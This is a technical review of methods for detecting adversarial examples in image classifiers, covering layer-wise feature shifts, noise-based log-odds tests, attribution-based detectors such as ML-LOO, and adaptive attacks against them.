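An altered photograph of a cat is almost identical to the original at the input, but by the last layer "dog" has the highest logit. Somewhere in between, its hidden-layer outputs must move away from those of the original and towards those of dogs. A detector that uses a single layer works best after that point. Detectors that combine layers need a way to weight them, and the Mahalanobis detector learns a weight for each layer.

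### Where the change happens

*Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) classified adversarial examples by their nearest neighbours in each layer. Accuracy fell with depth, and in the deep layers the adversarial examples lay among images of the wrong classes. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) similarly hypothesizes that the difference between adversarial examples and natural data is easier to see in successive hidden layers than in the pixels.

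The difference between an image and its altered version can grow steadily from layer to layer or jump at a few layers. Each layer multiplies the difference by some factor. Five layers that each double it make it 32 times larger, and so does one layer that multiplies it by 32 while the other four leave it unchanged. In the second case, a detector that used a layer before the jump could easily miss the attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared this growth under attacks and under harmless changes to images. Growth under attacks exceeded the harmless range much more often, and did so at only a few layers.

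*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) reports a similar jump in a network called DENSER, attacked with a variant of projected gradient descent. The t-SNE method places high-dimensional points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. Natural and altered images differed little up to a middle layer and began to diverge in the convolutional layer right after it. In the last layer, almost no natural and altered points overlapped. These maps are good for spotting groups, but the distances between groups mean little, so the maps do not measure how large a difference is.

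### Early and late layers

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, traced the vulnerability of networks to their early layers. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, found the final layer the most sensitive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, found shifts in a layer with 512 channels, probably a late one, and did not compare layers. The three studies measured very different things:

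| Study | Networks and data | Attack | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and Breuel | VGG and ResNet on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Projected gradient descent, 200 steps | Accuracy under attack after partial retraining; t-SNE maps of hidden-layer outputs |
| Wang and colleagues | A ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent, 100 steps; Carlini–Wagner | Mean and standard deviation of feature maps |
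| Paul and Zuzak | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a three-layer network on MNIST | Projected gradient descent, 40 steps | Power consumption of the chip that runs the network |

Siddiqui and Breuel split each network into six modules and trained it on either natural or adversarial images. They then reset some modules and retrained them on the other kind of image, keeping the rest fixed. On CIFAR-10, a network withstood attacks only if its early modules had been trained on adversarial images. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on natural images removed its robustness but had little effect on its accuracy on natural images. In a ResNet-18, the first layer contributed the most to robustness, and the gains levelled off after the seventh.

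The middle modules also mattered on ImageNet, so Siddiqui and Breuel's conclusion that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness is too strong for that dataset.

These experiments identify the layers that make an attack possible, which may not be the layers where it is easiest to detect. Suppose an attack shifts a first-layer output by 0.2 standard deviations, and later layers enlarge the shift to 3 standard deviations. A statistic based on the shifted output would have an AUC of 0.56 in the first layer and 0.98 in the last. Retraining the first layer to remove the small shift would still stop the attack, because the later layers would have no shift to enlarge.

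The t-SNE maps in the same study also show the clearest separation in the late layers, which is consistent with the power measurements. Siddiqui and Breuel took hidden-layer outputs from 100 random positions in each of 1,000 images, after each of four blocks of a ResNet-50. The natural and adversarial outputs already had visibly different densities after the first block, and they barely overlapped after the fourth.

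The power measurements are weak evidence about differences between layers. A chip's power consumption depends partly on the numbers it processes, so unusual hidden-layer outputs can affect it. For each layer, Paul and Zuzak recorded the voltage across a resistor and correlated the recording with one from a natural image of the predicted class. They then used a t-test to compare this correlation with the correlations for other natural images. The p-value was lowest in the final layer of both networks, but they tested only one adversarial image per network. A small difference in an early layer could be detectable in Siddiqui and Breuel's 100,000 outputs but not in one noisy recording.

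The p-values are also hard to interpret. The test's formula divides the difference by s/√n, the standard error of a mean. If n is the number of natural images in the comparison, about 100, then at the study's threshold of 0.00001 the formula would flag any image whose correlation is more than about 0.47 standard deviations from the average. That would include nearly two thirds of natural images. Paul and Zuzak report no false positives, so they probably used a different calculation.

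They also examined the final layer's outputs for MNIST zeros that three attacks had made the network classify as sixes. These outputs were far from the average for natural zeros, but outputs for natural sixes would be too, so the distance measures the change of class and does not show that the outputs are unusual for a six. Their comparison of power traces is more informative because it used a natural six as the reference and still separated the two groups.

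Researchers still disagree about where adversarial examples end up. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* places them within the wrong classes, while Siddiqui and Breuel argue that attacks produce combinations of outputs that natural images do not. Both can be right if the first finding is only about which class is closest, and the adversarial examples stop short of the natural images in that class, as Feinman and colleagues expected.

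In networks trained on adversarial examples, the natural and adversarial densities nearly matched in all four blocks, even in their individual peaks, though attacks still succeeded fairly often. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that the successful attacks probably turn natural-looking outputs of one class into natural-looking outputs of another. If so, the separation in their other maps is specific to attacks on ordinary networks, and detectors might have much less difference to measure in a network that is already robust.

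### Shifts in the mean and spread of feature maps

Even a robust network can show a difference in other statistics. Wang and colleagues found that attacks changed the distribution of feature maps in a network that had undergone a form of adversarial training. A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position in the image, and each filter's grid of outputs is a feature map, or channel. A two-by-two map with values 0, 2, 4 and 2 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Wang and colleagues computed these two numbers for each channel in each image, then averaged them over the 512 channels.

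The means and the within-map variances both varied less from image to image after the Carlini–Wagner attack and after projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. Wang and colleagues also offer proofs that, "with a high probability", attacks reduce the variance of the means and both the average and the variance of the within-map variances. Their plots cover one network and two attacks, although they call the shift universal.

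Kamoi and Kobayashi saw the opposite in a ResNet, where fast gradient sign examples were more spread out than natural images. The averaging over channels could explain the difference, in which case the results don't conflict. Suppose two natural images have outputs of (1, 1) and (3, 3) in two channels, and an attack changes them to (0, 4) and (4, 0). The variance in each channel rises from 1 to 4. But the two images' averages over the channels change from 1 and 3 to 2 and 2, so the variance of the average falls from 1 to 0.

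Wang and colleagues built a defence that widens the shrunken distributions again. For a feature map z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

μ̂ = μ + α · e₁ · S_μ, σ̂ = σ + β · e₂ · S_σ, ẑ = σ̂ · (z − μ)/σ + μ̂.

Here e₁ and e₂ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, S_μ and S_σ are the standard deviations of μ and σ across the current batch of images, and α and β set the strength of the noise. For the map above, with S_μ = 0.5, S_σ = 0.2, α = β = 1, e₁ = 1 and e₂ = −1, the new mean is 2.5 and the new standard deviation is 1.21. The values 0, 2, 4 and 2 become 0.78, 2.5, 4.22 and 2.5.

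This raised accuracy considerably against ten-step projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. Wang and colleagues trained networks on natural images with and without the defence:

| Data | Natural images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% → 91.6% | 5.3% → 69.0% |
| SVHN | 96.1% → 96.1% | 8.8% → 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0% → 73.0% | 8.3% → 37.0% |

The gain may arise simply because randomness makes the network harder to attack, so it does not confirm that the defence works by repairing the shift. With α = 1, independent noise doubles the variance of the means whether or not the images have been attacked, and it cannot restore what distinguished one image from another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that robustness falls dramatically under stronger attacks if the network was trained only on natural images, so for those attacks they add the defence to adversarially trained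 networks. With the defence, many of these networks that the Carlini–Wagner attack had defeated reached 50% to 80% accuracy against it.

### Log-odds under noise

Random noise can also help to detect an attack. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add noise to the input and record how the logits move. If the network predicts class y, the log-odds of another class z are

f_{y,z}(x) = Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y,

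which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two softmax scores. These are negative for every class except the predicted one. For a noise vector η, the shift is

g_{y,z}(x, η) = f_{y,z}(x + η) − f_{y,z}(x).

A positive shift means that noise makes class z look more plausible.

Some shifts are normal. Noise tends to make the network a little less certain of any image, and it probably moves a dog towards "cat" more than towards "truck". Roth and colleagues therefore measure the mean μ_{y,z} and standard deviation σ_{y,z} of the shift on natural images of class y, and standardise:

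score_{y,z}(x) = (average of g_{y,z}(x, η) over many noise draws − μ_{y,z}) / σ_{y,z}.

Each pair of classes has its own threshold, chosen to keep false alarms at about 1%. The detector flags the input if any score reaches its threshold. The simplest form of the correction then replaces the prediction with the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most.

Suppose a network labels an altered image of a cat "dog", with log-odds of −5 for "cat" and −8 for "truck". Over many noisy copies, the log-odds average −3 and −7.5, so the shifts are 2 and 0.5. For natural images of dogs, the shift towards "cat" has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the shift towards "truck" has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standardized scores are therefore 4 and 1. If both thresholds are 2.5, the detector flags the image and corrects the label to "cat". On average, the network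 would still score "dog" above "cat" for the noisy copies, because the log-odds of "cat" are still negative. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, noise also raised the true class's score without making it the highest.

The noise component of Zhou and colleagues' USAD uses the covariance of the noisy hidden-layer outputs. Covariance does not measure the shift in the average that Roth and colleagues test.

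### Adversarial cones

If the logits were linear functions of the pixels, zero-mean noise would leave the average log-odds unchanged for every input. The noise's tendency to favour the true class must therefore come from how the network's outputs curve near an adversarial example. For a CIFAR-10 image, the component of a random noise vector along the attacker's perturbation is typically only about 1/55 (1/√3072) of the vector's length, so nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the perturbation.

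Roth and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples sit in narrow cones surrounded by the true class. Let t be how far an image has moved along the path from the original cat (t = 0) to the adversarial example (t = 1), and let s be its perpendicular distance from that path. Suppose the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" are 1 − 2t + s. The classifier then predicts "dog" only where s is less than 2t − 1, a cone that starts halfway along the path and widens. At the adversarial example the log-odds are −1, and noise that moves the image sideways by 0.5 raises them to −0.5. The increase is the same in every sideways direction, so it does not cancel when averaged over random noise.

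To look for such cones, they averaged the network's score for the true class over planes spanned by the perturbation and a random perpendicular direction. The average showed a cone-shaped region of low scores around the adversarial example, with higher scores on both sides.

They also found that adversarial examples were farther from the nearest decision boundary than natural images, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness to the boundary does not explain why noise disturbs adversarial examples more. The statistic therefore does not depend on near-ties in the way that local intrinsic dimensionality seemed to at κ = 0. Adversarial examples were also much closer to their own originals than to any other image, with a distance ratio of about 0.075 at a budget of 8/255, so it is plausible that noise would move one back towards its original class. Why networks have such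 cones is an open question.

### Detection and correction results

Roth and colleagues tested the detector against projected gradient descent with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The table gives each network's ordinary error rate as well:

| Network and data | Natural images misclassified | Natural images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.8% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
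| Seven-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| Four-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 26.5% | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 23.5% | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 26.7% | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The two middle columns help to show whether the test responds to attacks or to wrong predictions in general. If the false alarm rates cover the whole test set, the test flagged at most 5% of the wide ResNet's mistakes on natural images and at most 13% of the seven-layer network's, even if every natural image it flagged was a mistake. So most misclassified natural images do not drift back towards the true class under noise, or do not drift far enough to reach the threshold.

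Correction worked nearly as well as detection. It raised the wide ResNet's accuracy under projected gradient descent from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on natural images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. These figures come from a more elaborate correction than the simple rule. It uses a logistic regression trained on adversarial examples, which the detector does not need.

On the seven-layer network, the test also detected 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner examples, though with a false positive rate of 4.8%. On the wide ResNet, an attack that took the noise into account reduced detection to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives, and lowered accuracy after correction to 56.0%.

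Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, repeated the test on a ResNet-56 and CIFAR-10 with four levels of noise. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 38.2% of adversarial examples with the weakest noise and 96.1% to 96.9% with the other three. The high detection rate with the strongest noise is surprising, because that noise has a standard deviation of 10 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. It pushes about 92% of the pixel values to one extreme or the other, almost at random, which leaves very little of the image and nothing of any cone around it.

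The noisy logits must then be nearly the same for every input, and the shift mostly reflects the image's logits before noise was added. Those logits were probably extreme, because the attack was set to produce very high confidence (κ = 50). A high detection rate on this test is therefore not always evidence of a cone. Hosseini and colleagues also found adversarial examples that are nearly as stable under noise as natural images, so the drift towards the true class is a property of common attacks, not of adversarial examples in general.

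## Feature attributions of adversarial inputs

Feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to the prediction separately, whereas the noise test of Roth and colleagues disturbs every pixel at once. Yang and colleagues noticed that a Carlini–Wagner attack, which changes an image too little for a person to see, changes its attribution scores drastically. They built their ML-LOO detector on this observation.

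### Four ways to score a feature

ML-LOO uses leave-one-out scores. This method replaces one feature with a fixed reference value, such as 0, and records how much the probability of the predicted class drops:

φᵢ(x) = f_c(x) − f_c(x₍ᵢ₎).

Here c is the class the network predicts for the full image x, and x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with feature i masked. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 and masking one pixel lowers it to 0.88, that pixel scores 0.02. A negative score means masking the pixel raises the probability of the predicted class.

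A gradient score is the slope of the class score with respect to the feature, so it describes the effect of a tiny change and not of removing the feature. Integrated gradients average this slope along a straight line from a baseline image x′, often all black, to the actual image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Shapley values come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, where features are added to the baseline one at a time and the average is over every possible order. SHAP is a family of methods for approximating these values.

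The four methods can disagree even on a tiny model. Suppose the score is f = min(1, x₁ + 0.5x₂), both pixels are 1, and the baseline is 0 for both:

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The gradient is zero because the score has reached its maximum, so small changes don't affect it. *eXIAA* (2025) mentions that integrated gradients improved on this saturation problem. Leave-one-out gives the second pixel no credit because the first is enough by itself. Only integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to 1, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

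The methods also differ in how much computation they need. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and integrated gradients repeat this at many points along the line. Leave-one-out needs one evaluation per feature plus one for the full image. If each colour value counts as a feature, that is 3,073 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image and 268,204 for an image at Inception v3's resolution. Exact Shapley values need an evaluation for every subset of the features, which means 256 for eight pixels and too many to compute for a photograph. Yang and colleagues list the number of evaluations as a limitation of their method and suggest scoring only a random sample of pixels.

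Leave-one-out scores also depend on the reference value. If the reference is black, a black pixel scores exactly zero, no matter how much the network relies on it being dark. If the reference is grey, the same pixel could have the highest score in the image.

### Measuring the spread of the scores

Yang and colleagues found that the scores of adversarial images are more spread out than those of natural images, and compared three measures of this spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The median absolute deviation is the median distance from the median. The interquartile range is the 75th percentile minus the 25th.

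Suppose an eight-pixel image has the scores −0.03, −0.01, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. The mean and the median are both 0. The squared scores average 0.000275, so the standard deviation is 0.017. Sorted by size, the distances from the median are 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03, so the median absolute deviation is 0.01. The quartiles are −0.01 and 0.01, so the interquartile range is 0.02.

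The table compares this image with two others. In one, the last score is 0.43 instead of 0.03. In the other, the scores are −0.09, −0.05, −0.05, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.09.

| Image | Standard deviation | Median absolute deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.017 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| One outlier | 0.144 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| All scores more spread out | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

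A single outlier raises the standard deviation more than eightfold, so the image with the outlier is the most dispersed of the three by that measure. The other two measures are the same as for the original image.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, most images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack had more dispersed attribution scores than a typical natural image on all three measures. Yang and colleagues chose the interquartile range because it had the highest AUC against each of three attacks. In an appendix to their preprint, they tried the interquartile range of integrated gradients, which detected attacks reasonably well but less well than leave-one-out.

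### Why confidence matters

Yang and colleagues conjecture that the scores spread out because attacks push images into an unstable region of the decision surface. The softmax alone could produce much of the same effect. Suppose there are two classes, and masking a certain pixel always lowers the predicted class's lead in the logits by 0.1:

| Image | Lead before masking | Probability before and after | Score |
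|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 7 | 0.99909, 0.99899 | 0.0001 |
| Adversarial, just past the boundary | 0.1 | 0.525, 0.500 | 0.025 |
| Adversarial, high confidence | 10 | 0.999955, 0.999950 | 0.000005 |

The pixel has the same effect on the logits in all three images, but its score is about 260 times higher for the adversarial example near the boundary than for the natural image. If every pixel's score rises by this factor, so does the interquartile range. The statistic would then mainly detect inputs near the decision boundary, as local intrinsic dimensionality seems to at κ = 0. A natural image that is hard for the network to classify would also have widely spread scores.

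The last row shows why the statistic fails on high-confidence examples. Once the wrong class leads by 10, the softmax is so flat that the scores are smaller than those of the natural image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both the interquartile range of the output layer's attributions and the detectors they compared it with have this weakness.

They fix it by scoring the pixels' effects on neurons in the middle of the network. For a neuron whose output is fₙ(x), the score of pixel i is

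φᵢ(x) = fₙ(x) − fₙ(x₍ᵢ₎).

If the neuron's output is 5.0 for the full image and 4.6 with the pixel masked, the pixel's score is 0.4, regardless of the final prediction's confidence. Scoring middle-layer neurons requires no extra evaluations, because the network already computes their outputs each time it processes a masked image. A logistic regression then combines the dispersion values of many neurons into one detection score.

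Yang and colleagues expect this to work because an adversarial example's hidden-layer outputs gradually drift from the original's, so the middle layers should still carry signs of uncertainty that the output layer has lost. A simpler possible explanation is that the softmax can't flatten the middle neurons' scores because they come before it. Computing attributions from the logits would help separate the two explanations. If those attributions restored detection just as well, the drift through the middle layers wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

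### How well ML-LOO detects attacks

For each attack, Yang and colleagues made 2,000 adversarial examples from correctly classified test images. They trained the detectors on 1,000 of them together with the 1,000 natural originals, and tested on the other 1,000 and their originals. The results for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Detector | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% |
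|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Density and dropout | 0.623 | 1% | 9% |
| ResNet | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.990 | 55% | 98% |
| ResNet | Mahalanobis | 0.962 | 57% | 95% |
| ResNet | ML-LOO | 0.995 | 86% | 98% |
| DenseNet | Density and dropout | 0.679 | 6% | 13% |
| DenseNet | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.958 | 30% | 79% |
| DenseNet | Mahalanobis | 0.966 | 48% | 91% |
| DenseNet | ML-LOO | 0.977 | 33% | 84% |

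ML-LOO had the highest AUC on both networks. Its AUC was only 0.018 lower on DenseNet than on ResNet, but the share of attacks it detected at a 1% false positive rate fell from 86% to 33%. At false positive rates of 1% and 5%, the Mahalanobis score detected more of the attacks on DenseNet than ML-LOO did, despite its lower AUC. A 1% false positive rate corresponds to ten natural images here, so the exact detection percentages at that rate are uncertain.

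ML-LOO did better still against projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method, with AUCs of at least 0.997 on both networks. Other methods did better in a few cases. On DenseNet, for example, ML-LOO caught 31% of examples from the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions, at a 1% false positive rate. The Mahalanobis score caught 62% and local intrinsic dimensionality caught 58%.

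On MNIST, ML-LOO had an AUC of 1.000 against all six attacks, perhaps partly because of the masking value. About four fifths of a typical digit image is black. If the masking value is also black, those pixels score exactly zero, so both quartiles and the interquartile range are zero too. An attack that faintly brightens the background makes the range positive, whether or not it changes the prediction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the saliency-map attack changes too few pixels to move the quartiles.

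The natural images in these tests were all correctly classified and had no added noise, so the experiments don't show whether ML-LOO also flags noisy images or natural images that the classifier gets wrong. Feinman and colleagues partly addressed this question for their own detector by using noisy images as controls.

### Mixed confidence and unfamiliar attacks

A separate experiment tested the middle-layer idea more directly. Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on Carlini–Wagner examples with confidence settings drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. These examples were about as confident as natural images, so confidence alone was of little use for telling them apart. The researchers then tested the detectors at three levels of confidence:

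| Test examples | ML-LOO, AUC | ML-LOO, detected at 1% false positives | Mahalanobis, AUC | Local intrinsic dimensionality, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting of 0 | 0.711 | 12% | 0.641 | 0.445 |
| Mixed, 1 to 29 | 0.840 | 25% | 0.640 | 0.649 |
| Setting of 50 | 0.988 | 87% | 0.966 | 0.816 |

ML-LOO did best at every level, so the middle layers hold useful information beyond confidence. But the AUC of 0.840 is probably a fairer measure of how useful that information is than 0.995. The examples with a setting of 50 are easier to detect, perhaps because the model is more confident about them than it usually is about natural images.

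For examples with a setting of 0, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.995 after training on the same kind of example and 0.711 after training on mixed examples. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern with local intrinsic dimensionality, probably because one logistic regression can't work well for both low-confidence and high-confidence examples.

ML-LOO also transfers unevenly between attacks. After training on Carlini–Wagner examples from the ResNet, it had AUCs of 0.992 for DeepFool, 0.994 for the Boundary Attack and 0.984 for the saliency-map attack. These attacks look for a small change just large enough to make the prediction wrong, so their examples usually end up close to the decision boundary. The AUC was 0.879 for projected gradient descent and 0.796 for the fast gradient sign method, where ML-LOO detected only 4% of examples at a 1% false positive rate. Those two attacks use a fixed budget,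 which can take an image well past the boundary. The results fit the claim that attacks whose examples lie near the boundary resemble one another, which is narrower than Yang and colleagues' suggestion that attacks might share common features.

### Masking the highest-scoring pixels

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha et al. (2019) computed integrated gradients with a black baseline, blacked out the pixels with the highest positive attribution scores, and checked whether the network's label changed. They expected adversarial predictions to depend on a few influential pixels and to change when those pixels were removed.

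The table gives the share of images whose label changed:

| Data and share masked | Natural | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top 20% | 19% | 72% | 68% | 67% | 53% |
| ImageNet, top 0.4% | 33% | 71% to 76% | 71% | 95% | 97% |

Adversarial images changed label much more often than natural ones on both datasets. As a detector, though, the test would wrongly flag one in five natural digits and one in three natural photographs. Masking fewer pixels reduces the false alarms, but even with only the top 0.1% masked on ImageNet, 18% of natural images still changed label.

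It is also unclear how much the attribution scores contribute to these results. An image just past the decision boundary might change label after almost any disturbance, and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for small perturbations, had the highest rates on ImageNet. On MNIST, however, Carlini–Wagner had the lowest rate of the four attacks. The results do not include the natural control of masking the same number of random pixels.

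Jha and colleagues use a theorem to justify checking only the most heavily masked image. According to the theorem, if masking some subset of the selected pixels changes the label, masking all of them does too. The theorem assumes that each pixel with a positive score supports the prediction whichever other pixels are present, which need not be true of deep networks. Integrated gradients average slopes along one path, so removing a pixel with a positive score can strengthen the prediction.

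The evidence is strongest for patches, which are conspicuous stickers that an attacker can print and place in a scene. Out of 1,000 ImageNet images, a banana patch fooled the network on 347, a toaster patch on 376 and a baseball patch on 747. For each patch, masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label of more than 98% of the fooled images. Most of the masked pixels were in the patch.

Patches also show why one study can find adversarial attributions concentrated while another finds them dispersed. The baseball patch covered 50 by 50 pixels, or 2.8% of an image at Inception v3's resolution. Even if every pixel in the patch had an enormous score, the interquartile range would not change unless the scores outside the patch changed too. The standard deviation would rise sharply, as it did in the eight-pixel example with one outlier. A detector that uses only the interquartile range could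 therefore miss the attacks that masking catches best.

### Signatures from the last hidden layer

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used SHAP to compute how much each neuron in the layer before the output, rather than each pixel, contributed to each class. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, with 64 neurons and ten classes, this gives 640 numbers per image, which they call its signature. They then trained a small neural network to distinguish the signatures of adversarial images from those of natural ones.

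The detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. When Fidel and colleagues left each attack out of the training data in turn and tested on it, the overall AUCs were about the same, 0.965 and 0.973. They take this as evidence that the method captures an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. But they count each pairing of an algorithm with a distance measure as a separate attack, so when they left out an algorithm's L₂ version, the training data could still contain its L∞ version. Some of the left-out attacks may therefore have been similar to attacks in the training data.

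One of their illustrations shows an altered car that the network labels "cat". Its signature shares some rows with those of natural cars and a cluster of high values with those of natural cats. Fidel and colleagues speculate that the attack changed the car's non-robust features but not its robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments would lead one to expect this kind of mixture.

These signatures are closely tied to the hidden-layer statistics of the earlier detectors. The logits are a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs, and for a weighted sum of independent features the Shapley value has a simple form:

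contribution of neuron i to class j = wᵢⱼ · (hᵢ − average hᵢ).

A neuron with an output of 3, an average output of 1 and a weight of 0.5 for "cat" contributes (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.0 to that class. If the method explains the logits, the 640 numbers are just ten rescaled copies of the same 64 outputs. If it explains the softmax probabilities, the signature is still computed from those 64 outputs, so it can't add information about the image. The good results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of the last hidden layer than for the value of attribution, unless the signature makes the information easier for the detector to learn. Training the same detector directly on the 64 outputs would show whether it does.

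Fidel and colleagues left attacks designed against their detector to future work, saying that the SHAP computation is not differentiable. But for a weighted sum, the formula above is easy to differentiate, so non-differentiability may protect the detector less than they hoped.

### A 2025 re-test

Attacks Meet Interpretability, or AmI, is an explanation-based detector for face recognition that Tao and colleagues introduced in 2018. It finds neurons linked to recognisable features such as eyes and noses, then strengthens those neurons and weakens the rest. If the prediction changes, AmI flags the image as adversarial, on the theory that a sound prediction should depend on features that people understand.

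In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) could not reproduce AmI's published results with the default settings. For one patch attack, the detection rate was 19% instead of 97%. To match the published figures, they had to adjust the parameter β separately for different attacks. This parameter controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. Its default is 60, and the matching values ranged from 8 to 19.

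They also ran AmI on 6,705 images produced by a Carlini–Wagner attack, with β set to 5. The attack fooled the face recogniser on 1,320 of these images, and AmI flagged all of them. It also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images on which the recogniser was still correct, a false positive rate of 92%. Ma and Ye highlight the perfect detection rate at this setting, although they criticise the original evaluation for ignoring false positives. At β = 5, AmI seems to change nearly every prediction, so the results provide little evidence about whether adversarial images rely on features that people don't recognise.

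### The input, the model or the attribution method

An unusual attribution map might come from the image, the network or the way the attribution method computes its scores. One way to tell these causes apart is to look for altered images whose maps change but whose predicted labels don't. Jha and colleagues describe work by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou that produced such images, which looked the same as the originals.

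*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains why this is possible for gradient methods. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the edges. Suppose the score is x₂ + max(0, 10(x₁ − 1)). When x₁ rises from 0.999 to 1.001, the gradient for the first pixel jumps from 0 to 10, although the score rises by only 0.01. The review adds that attackers can make the change in the map arbitrarily large. That can't be true of a fixed network, because it has a finite number of pieces and therefore a largest possible jump.

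Leave-one-out is less fragile in this example. With a masking value of 0, the first pixel's score goes from 0 to 0.01, the same change as in the prediction. In general, a leave-one-out score is the difference between two predictions, so it can't change much unless at least one of them does. The dispersion in Yang and colleagues' experiments must therefore reflect how the network's predictions or neuron outputs vary around the altered image, including how close the image is to a boundary. The jumps that make gradient maps fragile don't explain it.

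The fragility of attribution maps is a problem for any gradient-based detector, though, even when the prediction is right. Someone could alter a correctly classified image just enough to give it an unusual map and trigger a false alarm, so an unusual map doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong.

How a network is trained also affects its attributions. Yang and colleagues cite Yeh and colleagues, who found gradient explanations less sensitive in an adversarially trained network, and Chalasani and colleagues, who proved a related result for logistic regression. Yang and colleagues infer that the sensitivity of attributions may come from the model instead of the attribution method. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats explanation quality as partly a property of the trained model, and reports that robust models often have sharper and sparser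 gradients.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of this sparsity. In a linear model, the damage an attack can do is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so training against attacks favours a small sum. Suppose the weights must satisfy w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 to classify an image. The weights (0.8, 0.4) have the shortest Euclidean length, but their absolute values sum to 1.2. For (1, 0) the sum is only 1, so an attack does less damage, and the gradient for the second pixel is zero.

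Their theorem extends this to networks with one hidden layer. The trained networks approach an optimal classifier as the data and the number of neurons grow, and the attack budget and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. No other optimal classifier has a lower average absolute sum of the gradient plus a penalty on complexity. The training objective in the theorem matches that of adversarial training only for certain loss functions. For others, Lunk and colleagues call the two "loosely equivalent". In their experiments, adversarial training also reduced the average absolute sum of the gradients.

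The normal range of a dispersion-based detector's statistic therefore depends on how the network was trained. If most pixels have almost no effect on a robust network, the interquartile range could be close to zero for both natural and adversarial images. Yang and colleagues expect ML-LOO to work better on adversarially trained networks, presumably because an attacker has to make larger changes. But Siddiqui and Breuel found that natural and adversarial hidden-layer outputs nearly match in robust networks, which suggests that ML-LOO would work worse on them.

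### Controlling the prediction and the attribution together

To evade a detector such as ML-LOO, an attacker has to control both the label and the attributions. Ordinary attacks change the label without controlling the attributions, and Ghorbani and colleagues changed only the attributions. Jha and colleagues argued that the attacks of the time could not control both, but they tested only attacks that were not designed to.

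Yang and colleagues did make the attempt, on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet. Their attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂ + c₁ · (penalty for the correct label) + c₂ · max(dispersion − τ, 0),

where τ is the detector's threshold at a 5% false positive rate. The last term is zero once the dispersion is low enough to pass. For each image, they raised c₂ until the detector no longer flagged the result, then checked whether the image still fooled the network:

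| Detector | Fools the network | Fools the detector | Fools both | Average L₂ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | – | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation, output layer only | 93% | 100% | 93% | 0.43 |
| ML-LOO with standard deviation | 52% | 100% | 52% | 1.23 |
| ML-LOO with interquartile range | 58% | 78% | 36% | 1.07 |

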